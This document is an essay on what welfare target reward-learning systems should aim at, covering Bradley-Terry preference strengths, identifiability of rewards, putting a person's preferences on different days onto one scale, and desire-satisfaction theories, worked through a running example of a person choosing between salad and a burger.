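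Behaviour also doesn't reveal wants that a person never has occasion to act on. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom. He proposes that a learner infer such wants from more basic ones. If Miriam gives catching flu a value of −20, and believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 30% to 10%, then being vaccinated is worth 4 to her. This could fill many gaps, but the 4 is the vaccine's value as a means of avoiding flu, so a designer who added it to Miriam's welfare on top of the value of avoiding flu would count the same benefit twice.

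### From choice frequencies to reward differences

In the standard model of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, a person doesn't always choose the option with the higher reward, but she does so more reliably when the difference is large. The probability that she chooses A over B is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

> P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Turned round, the formula gives the difference in reward from the frequency of her choices:

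> r(A) − r(B) = ln( P / (1 − P) )

If she picks A half the time, the difference is 0. At 80% it is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. At 95% it is ln 19, or about 2.94, so her preference is a little more than twice as strong as at 80%. At 99% it is about 4.60. If she picks A every time, the formula gives infinity, and engineers need a further assumption to get a usable number.

Differences add up across options. If she chooses A over B 80% of the time, and B over C 80% of the time, the difference between A and C is 2 × 1.39 ≈ 2.77, and the model predicts she will choose A over C about 94% of the time. This is how a reward model can estimate the strength of a preference from comparisons people make only once. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets typically contain just one comparison of any two answers. Such data don't show how often a labeller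 would pick the same answer if she saw the pair many times, so the estimate depends on how well the model generalises from other pairs.

Even perfect knowledge of the frequencies wouldn't settle the strengths, because consistent choice has two possible explanations. A fuller version of the formula multiplies the difference by a number β, which is high for people who make few mistakes:

> P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

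If someone picks A over B 95% of the time, the difference in reward could be 2.94 with β = 1, or 0.98 with β = 3. In the first case she has a fairly strong preference, and in the second a weak one that she acts on with little noise. Her choices determine only the product of β and the difference. Engineers usually set β to 1, which measures each person's preferences in units of her own noise.

The difficulty of the comparison also affects the noise. Whitfill and Slocum imagine two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake in one. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other dangerous medical advice. Labellers would choose the better answer nearly every time in both cases, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally large.

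### What the data leave open

Different reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even with infinite data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward function don't affect various kinds of data, and which don't affect the best policy.

The simplest change is to multiply every reward by the same positive number, which doesn't affect which policy earns the most. Another change, called potential shaping, moves reward between steps. For example, a system might get 2 extra points when Alice enters a restaurant and lose them when she leaves. If the designer adjusts these points for discounting, the total reward changes by the same amount for every course of events that starts from the same situation, so the best policy stays the same. In general, the designer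 assigns a number Φ(s) to each situation s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor.

| What the learner observes | Changes to the reward function it can't detect |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of behaviour, β known | None |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories, β known | Moving reward between steps |
| Choices between gambles on complete histories | Moving reward between steps; multiplying by a positive number |
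| Error-free comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | Multiplying by a positive number; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of rewards and leaves zero at zero |
| The best policy | Any change that keeps the same best actions |

(The table leaves out rewards for steps that can't happen or that nobody can reach.)

A learner can find out more from noisy comparisons than from error-free ones. If Alice always picked the better option, the learner would find out only the order of her preferences. If she sometimes picks the worse one, how often she does so shows how strongly she prefers the better one. As Skalse and colleagues stress, this depends on the noise having exactly the form the model assumes, and on knowing β. Many other kinds of noise wouldn't reveal the strength of her preferences at all.

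Comparisons of complete histories also can't show when reward occurs. If a fitted reward function gives Alice her points on Monday instead of Tuesday, that isn't evidence for the time-of-desire view, because a function that gives them on Tuesday would fit her answers just as well.

A change in utilities that the learner can't detect does no harm if it leaves the decision the same. The order of a person's preferences is enough to make the right choice when every option has a certain result, but not when results are uncertain. Suppose a learner knows only that Alice prefers salad to a burger and a burger to no dinner. Utilities of 10, 4 and 0 fit this order, and so do 10, 6 and 0. Now the learner must choose between a certain burger and a restaurant that is equally likely to serve salad or nothing. The restaurant has an expected utility of 5, so it is the better choice if the burger's utility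 is 4 but the worse one if it is 6.

Multiplying a single reward function by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour maximises it. But if a designer adds several reward functions together, as she must to combine Alice's preferences on Monday with Alice's preferences on Tuesday, multiplying one of them can change which behaviour maximises the sum.

### Asking people how strongly they prefer something

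Researchers have tried to overcome the limits of simple choices by collecting other evidence of strength, most commonly ratings on a graded scale. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged whether one was much better, slightly better or about the same. When some participants repeated the task three days later, the "slightly better" judgments proved unreliable, and the researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

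Stronger ratings do seem to help predict other people's choices. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes an audit of HelpSteer3, a public dataset of comparisons by several annotators. The audit hid one annotator's judgment of a pair and kept only pairs on which the remaining annotators all favoured the same answer. The hidden judgment agreed with theirs more often when they had expressed stronger preferences. This doesn't establish that the steps on the scale are equally large. It also doesn't show whether a strong rating reflects a bigger difference in quality or a difference that is easier to see, which is the same problem as with β.

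Response times are attractive as evidence of preference strength because collecting them takes no extra work from annotators. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, but some people decide quickly even when their preference is weak. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those by the same annotator. It sorts the comparisons in each group by speed and trains the reward model to predict larger differences for the faster ones. In tests on simulated people with known utilities, the method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61–83% of the data and recovered the distances between options better.

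It worked less well with real people. The researchers used MultiPref, a dataset of judgments from 227 crowdworkers, with four judgments per comparison, and tested the resulting reward models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. Response times did not help, perhaps because the annotators also had to explain and categorise their choices while being timed. Ratings of "slight" or "clear" preference improved the score by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement among the four annotators was the best signal and improved the score by 3.0 points.

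Agreement is an odd measure of strength, though, because it measures how widely a preference is shared, not how much anyone cares. Four people can all mildly prefer the answer without the spelling mistake. The benchmark also tests whether a model picks the better answer, and a model can improve at this without getting the distances right. Kaufmann and colleagues proposed a direct test, the correlation between true and predicted differences in utility, but they note that it can't be computed exactly for real people because nobody knows their true utilities.

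Whitfill and Slocum asked for amounts of money instead. They first prove that no training method using only the direction of people's preferences can always select the model people would most prefer. Suppose one model corrects a medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another makes two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, although the first is far better overall. Such trade-offs occur in practice. They followed 100 test examples through an ordinary training run, and the fit got worse on 27% of them even as it improved on average.

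Whitfill and Slocum then asked five labellers how much they would pay to get the better of two answers, and collected over 25,000 judgments. The labellers said this took about 6–10% longer than just picking an answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 55.92% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. The researchers also report that training on the amounts improved results on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark.

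These results suggest that people can report something about the strength of their preferences that their choices don't reveal, but the results don't show that the amounts measure welfare. A model trained on amounts ought to be better at predicting them, and labellers could exaggerate because they never had to pay. The method also assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the labeller. Even accurate answers would measure what she would give up for something, as Lois would give up a great deal to avoid the dinosaur, and that may differ from how much it improves her welfare.

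Since some labellers name larger sums than others, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's answers by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. This stops a labeller who thinks in hundreds of dollars from outweighing one who thinks in single dollars. It would also hide the difference between someone who cares a lot about the answers and someone who hardly cares. That may not matter much for their purpose, which is to estimate what one developer wants, but a designer who wants to compare Alice's preferences on different days needs to know how much she cares on each.

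### Putting Monday and Tuesday on one scale

If engineers fit a separate reward model to each day's data, the models have no common unit. Alice's three-day sum favours salad by 3 if the units are equal. But if Tuesday's unit is worth twice as much as the others, her 8 for the burger becomes 16, the sum is 6 − 16 + 5 = −5, and the burger wins by 5. The Bradley-Terry model could easily produce this mismatch. If hunger makes Alice answer twice as carelessly on Tuesday, β halves, and a model that assumes β is still 1 will underestimate the margin by half.

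Pettigrew needs a common scale because he proposes to decide by a weighted average of a person's past, present and future utilities. He considers several ways to find such a scale, most of them from the literature on comparing different people's utilities.

John Harsanyi proposed using empathy to compare the strength of different people's preferences. If Aneri knows her friends Ben and Camille well, she can ask whether she would rather be Ben in one situation or Camille in another. By considering gambles over such combinations, she can place both friends' preferences on a single scale. Similarly, Alice could ask on Monday whether it would be better to be her present self with a salad arranged for tomorrow, or tomorrow's hungry self with a burger. She might manage this, since most people know what a craving is like. But Pettigrew worries that empathy may fail for larger changes. Someone without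 children may be unable to imagine how she would value things as a parent, and the philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that she cannot.

Another proposal is to give every self's scale the same range, with 0 for that self's worst outcome and 1 for its best. Alice's numbers above follow this rule, with 10 in place of 1. Pettigrew rejects the rule with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible possibilities. Each one becomes his new worst outcome, so the outcomes between it and his best move up the scale, and his utility for lemon ice cream rises although he likes it no more than before.

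The same thing could change Alice's dinner. Suppose on Monday she reads about food poisoning, and it replaces going without dinner as her worst outcome. If food poisoning is so much worse that her old scale fits into the top third of the new one, her margin for salad shrinks from 6 to 2. The sum becomes 2 − 8 + 5 = −1, and the assistant orders the burger, even though the article didn't change how she feels about either meal. Dividing by the standard deviation has a similar weakness, since the result depends on which other options she judged that day.

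A third approach is to find something the person values equally at both times. Jacob Ross suggested a version of this for comparing moral theories, which may agree about some cases but not others. Aneri, who is deciding whether to become a police officer, might say that the job would change how much she values conformity but not how much she likes chocolate or vanilla ice cream. Pettigrew replies that no complete outcome keeps its value for her, because each one includes her career, and she will value every life as a police officer more once she is one. Even "eating chocolate ice cream" changes in value, because by then she will be certain that she is eating it as a police officer.

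The difference in utility between chocolate and vanilla, when everything else is equal, could stay the same. That would give her present and future selves the same unit, though not the same zero. This is enough for Alice's dinner, because the same three temporal selves exist whichever meal she gets. Adding 100 to all of Tuesday's utilities adds 100 to both options, so the comparison stays the same. But if one option would create a future self who doesn't exist under the other, as with Aneri's choice of career, the 100 might be added to only one option. Pettigrew therefore needs to fix the zero as well.

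He does so by matching a change in one option's value over time with a difference between two options at one time. Suppose that on Monday salad is worth 10 to Alice, the burger 4 and a frozen pizza 2. On Tuesday, she judges that the burger has gained as much as Monday's gap between salad and the burger, which is 6, and that salad has lost as much as Monday's gap between salad and the pizza, which is 8. These two judgments fix both the unit and the zero of Tuesday's scale relative to Monday's. On Monday's scale, the burger is now worth 10 and salad 2, so her Tuesday margin really is 8. If she had judged that the burger gained 12 and salad lost 10, the margin would be 16 and the burger would win the three-day sum.

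This is the best of the proposals, because it doesn't force every day to have the same range, and a person can at least understand the questions. Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to expect people to answer them, but he doesn't test this, and there are reasons to doubt it. On Tuesday, when salad hardly appeals to her, Alice has to remember how much it appealed to her on Monday. The method also relies on her to compare the days directly, rather than deriving the comparison from anything simpler, so if she misjudges how much the burger has gained, the common scale is wrong too.

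### Wants that vary in strength

Even with a perfect common scale, we would still have to choose which moment's strength to use. Concurrentists, who count a want only if the person has it when its object arrives, usually use the strength at that moment. This leads to what philosophers call the problem of unstable desires. A driver in a rage may want very strongly to shout at another motorist and forget about it five minutes later. A writer may want for years to finish a book but be tired of it on the day she finishes. If only the strength at the time counts, shouting could benefit the driver more than finishing the book benefits the writer.

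Heathwood noticed a related difficulty in 2005. The strength of a want can change while the thing wanted is still happening. He suggested treating each brief interval as a separate satisfied desire with its own strength, but this gives long activities too much weight. If an interval lasts a second, a 90-minute football match counts as 5,400 satisfied desires, while reaching the summit of Everest counts as one.

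A stability-adjusted desire theory takes the average strength of a want over the time a person has it, and gives more weight to wants that last longer. Suppose the writer's desire lasts five years with an average strength of 4, falling to 1 on the last day, and the driver's lasts five minutes with a strength of 9. Concurrentists would count the shouting as worth 9 and the book as worth 1. Multiplying average strength by duration reverses the order, but it makes the book worth over 200,000 times as much as the shouting, which also seems absurd.

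Defenders of the theory therefore let each additional period count for less than the one before. Suppose every want starts with a multiplier of 1, and the first full year adds 1, the second ½, the third ¼, and so on. After five years the multiplier is about 2.94. The book is then worth 4 × 2.94 = 11.8 and the shouting 9. This result is more believable, but it depends on how quickly the extra years lose their value, which the theory does not determine.

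Without the reduction for longer periods, average strength times duration equals the sum of the strength on each day, which is what the formula for W gives when all the weights K are 1. So a designer who counts all days equally has adopted the simplest version of the stability-adjusted theory, including its tendency to let weak but long-lasting wants outweigh everything else.

Critics could object that the theory makes it better to wait. If someone wants to go for a run at some point today, going in the evening benefits her more than going in the morning, because she will have had the desire for longer. An assistant trained on this target would have a reason to put off whatever she asked for. Defenders reply that delay often frustrates other wants, such as a thirsty person's want to avoid discomfort. They add that a want for something now is frustrated until it is satisfied, while a want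 with a wide time frame isn't frustrated by waiting. They accept that waiting can increase the benefit of achieving a lifelong ambition. This is plausible for an ambition like climbing Everest, but it is less plausible that waiting increases the benefit of the run.

Another objection is that the theory ignores whether a want is growing or fading. A want that rises steadily from 2 to 6 has the same average strength as one that falls from 6 to 2 over the same period, so the theory gives them equal value. But many people would think it better to get something when they want it most. Defenders answer that getting it then usually feels better, and that most people also want to feel good, so this second want can explain the difference.

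Under the theory, a learner needs a series of readings of a want, not just one, and it can't average them unless they share a unit. If the learner records a want as 6 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, the average is 4 when the unit is the same on both days, but if Tuesday's unit is worth twice Monday's, the average is 5 in Monday's units.

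## Which wants should the target count?

The formula for welfare counts every want, whatever it is for. If Alice wants a salad, a win for her team and the end of a distant war, each want enters the sum at its full strength. Parfit gave the standard counterexample. He imagines meeting a stranger with a disease thought to be fatal and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit hearing of it. If every want counts, the cure makes Parfit's life go better. He found this so implausible that he rejected the unrestricted theory.

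Philosophers call this the scope problem. Conditions on when a person has the want, or on whether they know it was fulfilled, don't solve it. Barrett (2025) points out in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* that the cure wouldn't seem to benefit Parfit even if he had kept wanting it for years and heard about it when it happened.

Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, accepts the implication. He wants people in the 29th century to flourish and, as a fan of prime numbers, he wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. He is prepared to say that he is better off if both are true. He keeps such wants because the account's breadth is also its main advantage over hedonism. It explains why a happy businessman is badly off if his family and colleagues secretly despise him. A rule that excluded wants about things outside a person's experience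 would exclude the want about the stranger, but also the businessman's wants for love and respect.

Counting people's wants about other people's lives causes trouble when a designer adds up the welfare of several people. A sick stranger's recovery then counts once for him and again for everyone who wished him well, so a patient with a thousand sympathisers counts for more than an equally sick patient with none.

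### For whose sake

Barrett proposes to count only what a person wants for her own sake. Philosophers usually describe a desire by who has it, what it is for and how strong it is. Barrett adds whose sake it is for. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and the object and strength of his want can be the same either way. A person can also want something for more than one person's sake. Someone working on a joint project may strongly want it to succeed for her own sake and weakly want it to succeed for her partner's.

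Parfit presumably wanted the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the cure did Parfit no good. Parents usually want their children to do well for the parents' sake as well as the children's, which explains why a child's illness can make a parent's life worse. The proposal also allows for self-sacrifice. Suppose Alice prefers giving away some money by a margin of 7 for the sake of the people it would help, and prefers keeping it by a margin of 3 for her own sake. If all her wants count, giving is better for her by 4 and she sacrifices nothing. On Barrett's view, only what she wants for her own sake counts, so giving is worse for her by 3.

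Critics may suspect that this is circular, since wanting something for your own sake might just mean wanting it because it is good for you, and "good for you" is what the theory was supposed to explain. Barrett replies with the example of a parent whose adult child is thriving but wicked. The parent can want the child to become a better person, for the child's sake, while admitting that this would lower the child's welfare. The reply is convincing, but it doesn't give a designer a definition. Barrett thinks the difference is a basic psychological fact, so there may be nothing simpler to measure.

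A learner can't infer the difference from ordinary choices, since the father will help his daughter prepare in either case. It would need answers to questions that separate his interests from hers, such as whether he would still want her to win if nobody ever found out that he was her father. The same distinction could change which dinner the target favors for Alice. Suppose her preference for salad on Monday has a strength of 6, and 4 of that is for the sake of her daughter, who worries about her. Only 2 would then count, the three-day sum would be 2 − 8 + 5 = −1, and the burger would win by 1. If Alice were asked only to choose between the two meals, her answers would be the same as before.

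The filter also leads an assistant whose only objective is Alice's welfare to try to talk her out of the donation, because her generous wants don't count. A designer who adopts the filter has to represent those wants somewhere else, perhaps as requests that the assistant carries out even though they don't benefit her.

A 2025 paper in *Analysis* departs further from the standard account by arguing that felt desire and aversion affect welfare, but satisfying a desire does not. If so, the stranger's cure does not affect Parfit's welfare, no matter whose sake he wanted it for, and a designer should measure how people feel rather than whether they got what they wanted.

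### Wants that serve as means

A learner can also count a benefit twice for one person, as with Miriam's flu vaccine. The same would happen if Alice wanted salad only for her health and the learner recorded salad and health as separate wants.

The remedy is to count a want only if it is basic, meaning that the person wants the thing for its own sake. But if all the salads in the training data were healthy, a function that rewards salad will fit Alice's choices as well as one that rewards health. The two reward functions differ only in unusual cases, such as when a restaurant serves a salad that is bad for her. The learner could ask Alice directly whether she would still want the salad if the burger were just as healthy.

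If she says no, the learner has found the right object, but it now needs information about how diet affects health. Suppose staying healthy is worth 100 to her, and her 6 comes from believing on Monday that one salad improves her chances of staying healthy by 6 percentage points. If it improves them by only 2 points, its value to her as a means is 2.

### Mistaken wants

This correction did not change Alice's basic wants. John Harsanyi, who made a person's own wants the ultimate criterion of what is good for him, corrected the wants themselves. *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* defines a person's informed preferences as those he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Suppose Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, but only medicine A would work. He actually prefers B, but his informed preference is for A, so A is better for him.

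Harsanyi also excludes "spurious" preferences, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands or a taste someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. But he doesn't let experts overrule a person's considered judgement. If a drug addict thinks carefully about the facts and concludes that he would be better off keeping his habit, Harsanyi accepts that as his informed preference.

Heathwood (2005), in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends counting a person's actual wants rather than idealised ones. He considers a thirsty man who wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted. Critics conclude that satisfying an ill-informed want can be bad for someone. Heathwood agrees that it can be bad overall but denies that it is bad in itself. Suppose quenching his thirst is worth 10 to the man, and the illness would frustrate other actual wants worth 30. Drinking then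 makes him worse off by 20. To judge the drink on its own, Heathwood compares the man's life with and without it, only up to the moment before the illness begins, and finds that he is better off over that period if he drinks.

Ron's case has an even simpler solution. He wants medicine B only as a means of getting well, so a learner that counts basic wants and knows which medicine works will choose A.

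The two theories give different answers when a mistake never frustrates anything else the person wants. Heathwood discusses someone who likes Muzak and has never developed a taste for Mozart. He allows that the Muzak listener may be worse off than a lover of Mozart, because the listener may get bored or have less intense desires. But suppose the listener never gets bored and wants his Muzak intensely, although he would prefer Mozart if he knew both well. On the actual-preference theory, he is missing nothing. An informed-preference theorist may disagree, but it would be strange to try to benefit him by playing Mozart he doesn't want to hear. Many theorists therefore ask what the informed person would want for his actual, uninformed self, which might be music lessons or just more Muzak.

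Heathwood's theory seems sufficient for everyday mistakes, as long as the system knows the facts and considers later wants. An assistant trained to maximise satisfaction over the next five minutes would ignore the thirsty man's later wants and hand him a glass of river water.

### Choices nobody has made

Harsanyi acknowledges that informed preferences are "theoretical constructs" that no one can observe directly, so the training data for reward learning don't contain the right answers. Ron chose B, so to assign a higher reward to A, the learner needs a model of idealisation, a rule that uses Ron's past choices and beliefs to predict what he would choose if he were better informed. The designer has to decide which facts are relevant, how Ron would learn them and how well he would reason about them.

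Almost any such model would choose A for Ron. The choice for Alice depends more on what the model has her imagine. A model in which she vividly imagines a heart attack on Tuesday may choose salad, while one in which she imagines the taste of each meal just as vividly may choose the burger. Engineers could test a model in part by telling people some new facts and checking whether it predicts how their choices change, but they couldn't test it on a fully informed Alice, because no such person exists.

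Behaviour alone also doesn't reveal which choices are mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann on learning people's biases together with their preferences. Even favouring simpler explanations can't rule out that people consistently act against their own preferences. Designers must therefore make assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues for a less demanding version. He distinguishes informed preferences from ideal ones, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He classes Harsanyi's definition with the ideal-preference versions, which he considers untenable. His own version requires only that a person's preferences be reasonably consistent and rest on accurate information about the options. How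 much information is enough may vary from case to case.

Some economists object that this assumes a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person. Fumagalli replies that one can reconstruct informed preferences without assuming one, and illustrates this with a method from Bernheim and Rangel. Under this method, one option is better for someone than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices vary with circumstances that shouldn't matter to her welfare, such as how a menu presents the dishes, the method doesn't rank the two options unless one of the choices rests on a demonstrable mistake. Researchers can look for mistakes by asking people factual questions about the options, or by tracking their eyes to see whether they looked at every option.

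This would work for Ron, whose error about the medicine is easy to demonstrate. But Alice chooses salad on Monday and the burger on Tuesday, and understands both meals on both days. If the day is a circumstance that shouldn't matter, the method doesn't settle which choice to count. Fumagalli accepts that a reconstruction may yield a range, such as upper and lower limits on what someone would pay. An ordinary reward function must return one number, so its designer would still need a reason to choose a point within the range.

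Fumagalli also argues that people tend to do better when they satisfy well-informed preferences, because ill-informed ones can stop them from achieving their own goals. This is probably true, but it supports Heathwood's view equally well. If a mistaken choice is bad for someone because it defeats her other goals, the sum of her actual wants already includes those goals.

### Pointless and malicious wants

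Some troubling wants don't depend on any mistake. John Rawls imagined a man whose only desire is to count blades of grass, and Fred Feldman imagined a terrorist who wants nothing more than to see children suffer. Barrett treats worthless wants, such as wanting to have exactly 92 friends, as a separate problem that he doesn't try to solve. Fumagalli reports that Harsanyi proposed excluding antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice.

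Heathwood counts them all. He thinks the terrorist is well off when he succeeds, and that this undeserved welfare is part of what outrages us. He adds that a theory of welfare doesn't imply that anyone ought to help the terrorist. That is a reasonable position for a philosopher of welfare, but a system trained only to maximise its user's welfare would help him. Its designer needs a further rule against harming others. To exclude the grass-counter as well, she would need a list of worthwhile activities, and the account would lose the neutrality that made it attractive.

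### Wanting to be badly off

One kind of want makes the formula contradict itself. Feldman published the puzzle in 2004, and Skow's *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* (2009) works through it with numbers. A self-loathing man wants to be badly off, meaning that his welfare is below zero. He wants this for its own sake, with strength 10. His other wants, for cold beer, salty peanuts and warm weather, are mostly frustrated and add up to −6.

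- Suppose he is badly off. Then he has what he wants, and his welfare is −6 + 10 = 4. This is above zero, so he is not badly off.
- Suppose he is not badly off. Then his want is frustrated, and his welfare is −6 − 10 = −16. This is below zero, so he is badly off.

A defender of the formula could deny that anyone can have this want. On one account, wanting something means being disposed to bring about some situations rather than others, and there is no consistent way to say which situations the man would bring about. Perhaps he instead wants his other wants to be frustrated.

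Skow finds this strained. Imagine that the man's only other want is for peanuts, with strength 20, and that he is eating some. His welfare is 20 − 10 = 10, and there is no contradiction. As he eats, his craving fades, and once it falls below 10 the contradiction appears. He would then have to stop wanting to be badly off, although from his point of view only the craving has changed. The puzzle also arises between two people. If A's only want is for B to be well off, and B's only want is for A to be badly off, the formula again has no consistent answer. It is hard to believe that two people couldn't have these wants.

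Skow prefers to let satisfaction come in degrees, from 1 for complete satisfaction to −1 for complete frustration. Suppose welfare W can range from −M to M. The simplest rule then sets the degree to which the man's want is satisfied at −W/M, which gives:

> W = −6 + 10 · (−W/M), so W = −6M / (M + 10)

If M is 40, his welfare is −4.8. He is badly off, and his want is satisfied to degree 0.12, which adds 1.2 to the −6 from his other wants. The solution also works with other rules, as long as the degree of satisfaction changes continuously with welfare, because some level of welfare will then make the two sides of the equation equal. But Skow has to deny that anyone can have a want to be badly off that is completely satisfied just below zero and not satisfied at all from zero upwards.

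Barrett's filter also removes some versions of the paradox. If the man wants to be badly off, but not for his own sake, then getting what he wants adds nothing to his welfare, which stays at −6. The contradiction returns only if he wants to be badly off for his own sake.

The paradox hardly matters in practice, because developers collect preferences about things like meals and chatbot answers, not about the user's total welfare. In a more likely case, which Heathwood takes from Richard Kraut, a guilt-ridden man looks for a dull and exhausting job to punish himself. An assistant might reasonably hesitate to help him, but the formula gives a consistent answer because his want is about a job.

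Degrees of satisfaction are useful beyond the paradox. Skow mentions a runner who wants to finish a marathon in three hours and finishes in 3:01. An all-or-nothing formula subtracts the full strength of his want, just as it would if he had never started. Skow gives no general rule for how close a miss must be to count in someone's favour, so a designer would have to set one for each kind of want.

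### Standards in place of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects to using even filtered preferences as a target. People construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of these more basic things. More information can correct a person's beliefs, but if her informed preferences change, it doesn't determine which ones a system should follow. Some of her preferences may also be morally unacceptable. And a single reward function can represent all her values only if she can trade them against one another.

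The paper proposes that AI systems should instead follow normative standards suited to their social roles. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant, which includes admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, leaving hard choices to her, respecting the values behind her requests and refusing to harm other people. The paper still accepts reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to weigh price against quality.

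It also argues that developers already train systems in roughly this way. When annotators compare chatbot answers, they typically judge how helpful, harmless or truthful each one is rather than report what they want for themselves. In those cases, designers have no reason to treat the resulting reward as a measure of anyone's welfare.

In this proposal, the people a system affects should negotiate its standards under fair conditions. According to the paper, they are likely to find it easier to agree on rules than on a ranking of all possible outcomes.

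But standards need justification too, and what people want is one possible justification. For example, a natural reason for an assistant to leave hard choices to its user is that people want to make those choices themselves. Negotiation also depends on wants, since people accept or reject a rule partly because of how it affects what they care about. Where no actual agreement exists, the paper suggests using norms that people would agree to. Nobody has made these choices either, so designers would need a model of idealisation for a whole group rather than for one person.

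Supporters of role-based standards can answer that an agreement has authority because it is fair, not because it satisfies the most wants. For example, most people might want a rule that a minority could reasonably reject. This is a good answer, and it means wants can be part of the justification for a standard without being all of it.

The standards would also have to become much more specific before an assistant could act on them. For example, the ideal of a good assistant supports two different orders for Alice on Tuesday. Her assistant could respect the values behind her Monday plan and order salad, or it could leave the choice to her and order the burger.

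## What should the target say when a person wants incompatible things at once?

Alice's 8 for the burger on Tuesday could be the difference between two opposing wants. Suppose her craving for the burger has strength 11, and her simultaneous desire to keep to her diet has strength 3. If she also wants the craving not to guide what she eats, and the designer excludes it for that reason, her preference on Tuesday becomes 3 for salad, and the three-day total for salad rises from 3 to 6 + 3 + 5 = 14.

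The weights K can't resolve this conflict because they depend only on dates, and Alice has both wants on the same day about the same meal. The designer needs a separate rule for conflicts within one person at one time.

### Adding and subtracting

The formula for welfare already contains such a rule, which is to add up the strengths. People make many everyday decisions in roughly this way, but the total hides the conflict. De Font-Reaulx complains that a utility function can show how much someone values an outcome but not why, and the same is true of this total. An Alice with a craving of 8 and no diet would have the same total as the Alice who is dieting. Only the dieting Alice would be glad if her assistant found a healthier burger, and an assistant that has stored only the 8 has no reason to look for one.

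A designer can check whether any single set of values fits a person's preferences. Suppose that on taste alone, Alice prefers the burger to pizza by 4 and pizza to salad by 7. For her diet, she prefers salad to pizza by 1 and pizza to the burger by 2, but she thinks about her diet only when salad is on the menu. She then reports preferring pizza to salad by 7 − 1 = 6 and the burger to salad by 11 − 3 = 8. When the choice is between the burger and pizza, she considers only taste and prefers the burger by 4. The margins of 4 and 6 imply that she prefers the burger to salad by 10, but she reported 8, so no assignment of one value to each food fits her answers.

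A single reward function can fit a set of margins only if they sum to zero around every loop of options. Here the loop from burger to pizza to salad and back gives 4 + 6 − 8 = 2, so no single reward function fits. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives this condition for preferences pooled from many people, which can form a cycle even if each person is consistent, but the algebra is the same for one person.

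If Alice's answers pass the test, one number per meal can describe them. But that number may not measure her welfare, since a drug addict's answers might pass too. A designer who adds up the strengths of a person's wants has decided that every want counts in proportion to its strength, whatever the person thinks of that want.

### Wants about wants

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) argues that utility functions deal badly with inner conflict. One example, taken from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is a drug addict who desires a drug and also desires not to desire it. Philosophers call the second desire a higher-order desire because it is about another desire.

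Alice's want that the craving not guide her is of this kind, and a designer could count it as one more want. If it has a strength of 4, the burger still wins on Tuesday, by 11 − 3 − 4 = 4. Alternatively, the designer could let it reduce the weight of the craving. At half weight, the craving counts for 5.5 and the burger wins by 2.5. Salad wins on Tuesday only if the craving's weight falls below 3/11, or about 27%, as it does under a veto, which sets the weight to zero.

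The argument for a veto is that Alice wants to choose without being guided by her craving. If the designer weighs that want against the craving and the craving wins, it has guided her anyway. This is a good argument when the person is an addict who hates his addiction. It is much less attractive when a man has grown up ashamed of his attraction to men and wants to be rid of it, because a veto would put the assistant on the side of the shame. Alice could also want her guilt about food not to guide her, and vetoing both the craving and the guilt would leave nothing to decide between the meals.

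To justify a veto, a designer would need evidence that Alice stands by her want about the craving after thinking about where that want came from, and that she means it to exclude the craving completely. The learner also has to record exactly what she wants, because if she wants not to *have* the craving, ordering salad doesn't satisfy that want. Even with all this evidence, the designer still decides that her considered view of a craving should override the craving.

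Some impulses are easier to exclude. Sotala describes a task called "Less Is More", in which children point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they will get the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats and end up with two. A learner that assumed they preferred the result of their choice would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. The learner can safely discount the impulse to point at the five treats, because acting on it gets the children fewer treats when they want more. It can't discount Alice's craving for the same reason, since acting on the craving gets her what she craves.

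### A long-run self and a short-run self

Behavioural economists have a more formal way to discount cravings. In a dual-self model, a person acts on a mixture of two utility functions. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, writes it as:

> U = λ · u_L + (1 − λ) · u_S

Here u_L is a long-run utility, u_S is a short-run utility, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the situation. When an addict sees something he associates with the drug, λ may drop for a while, so the short-run utility dominates.

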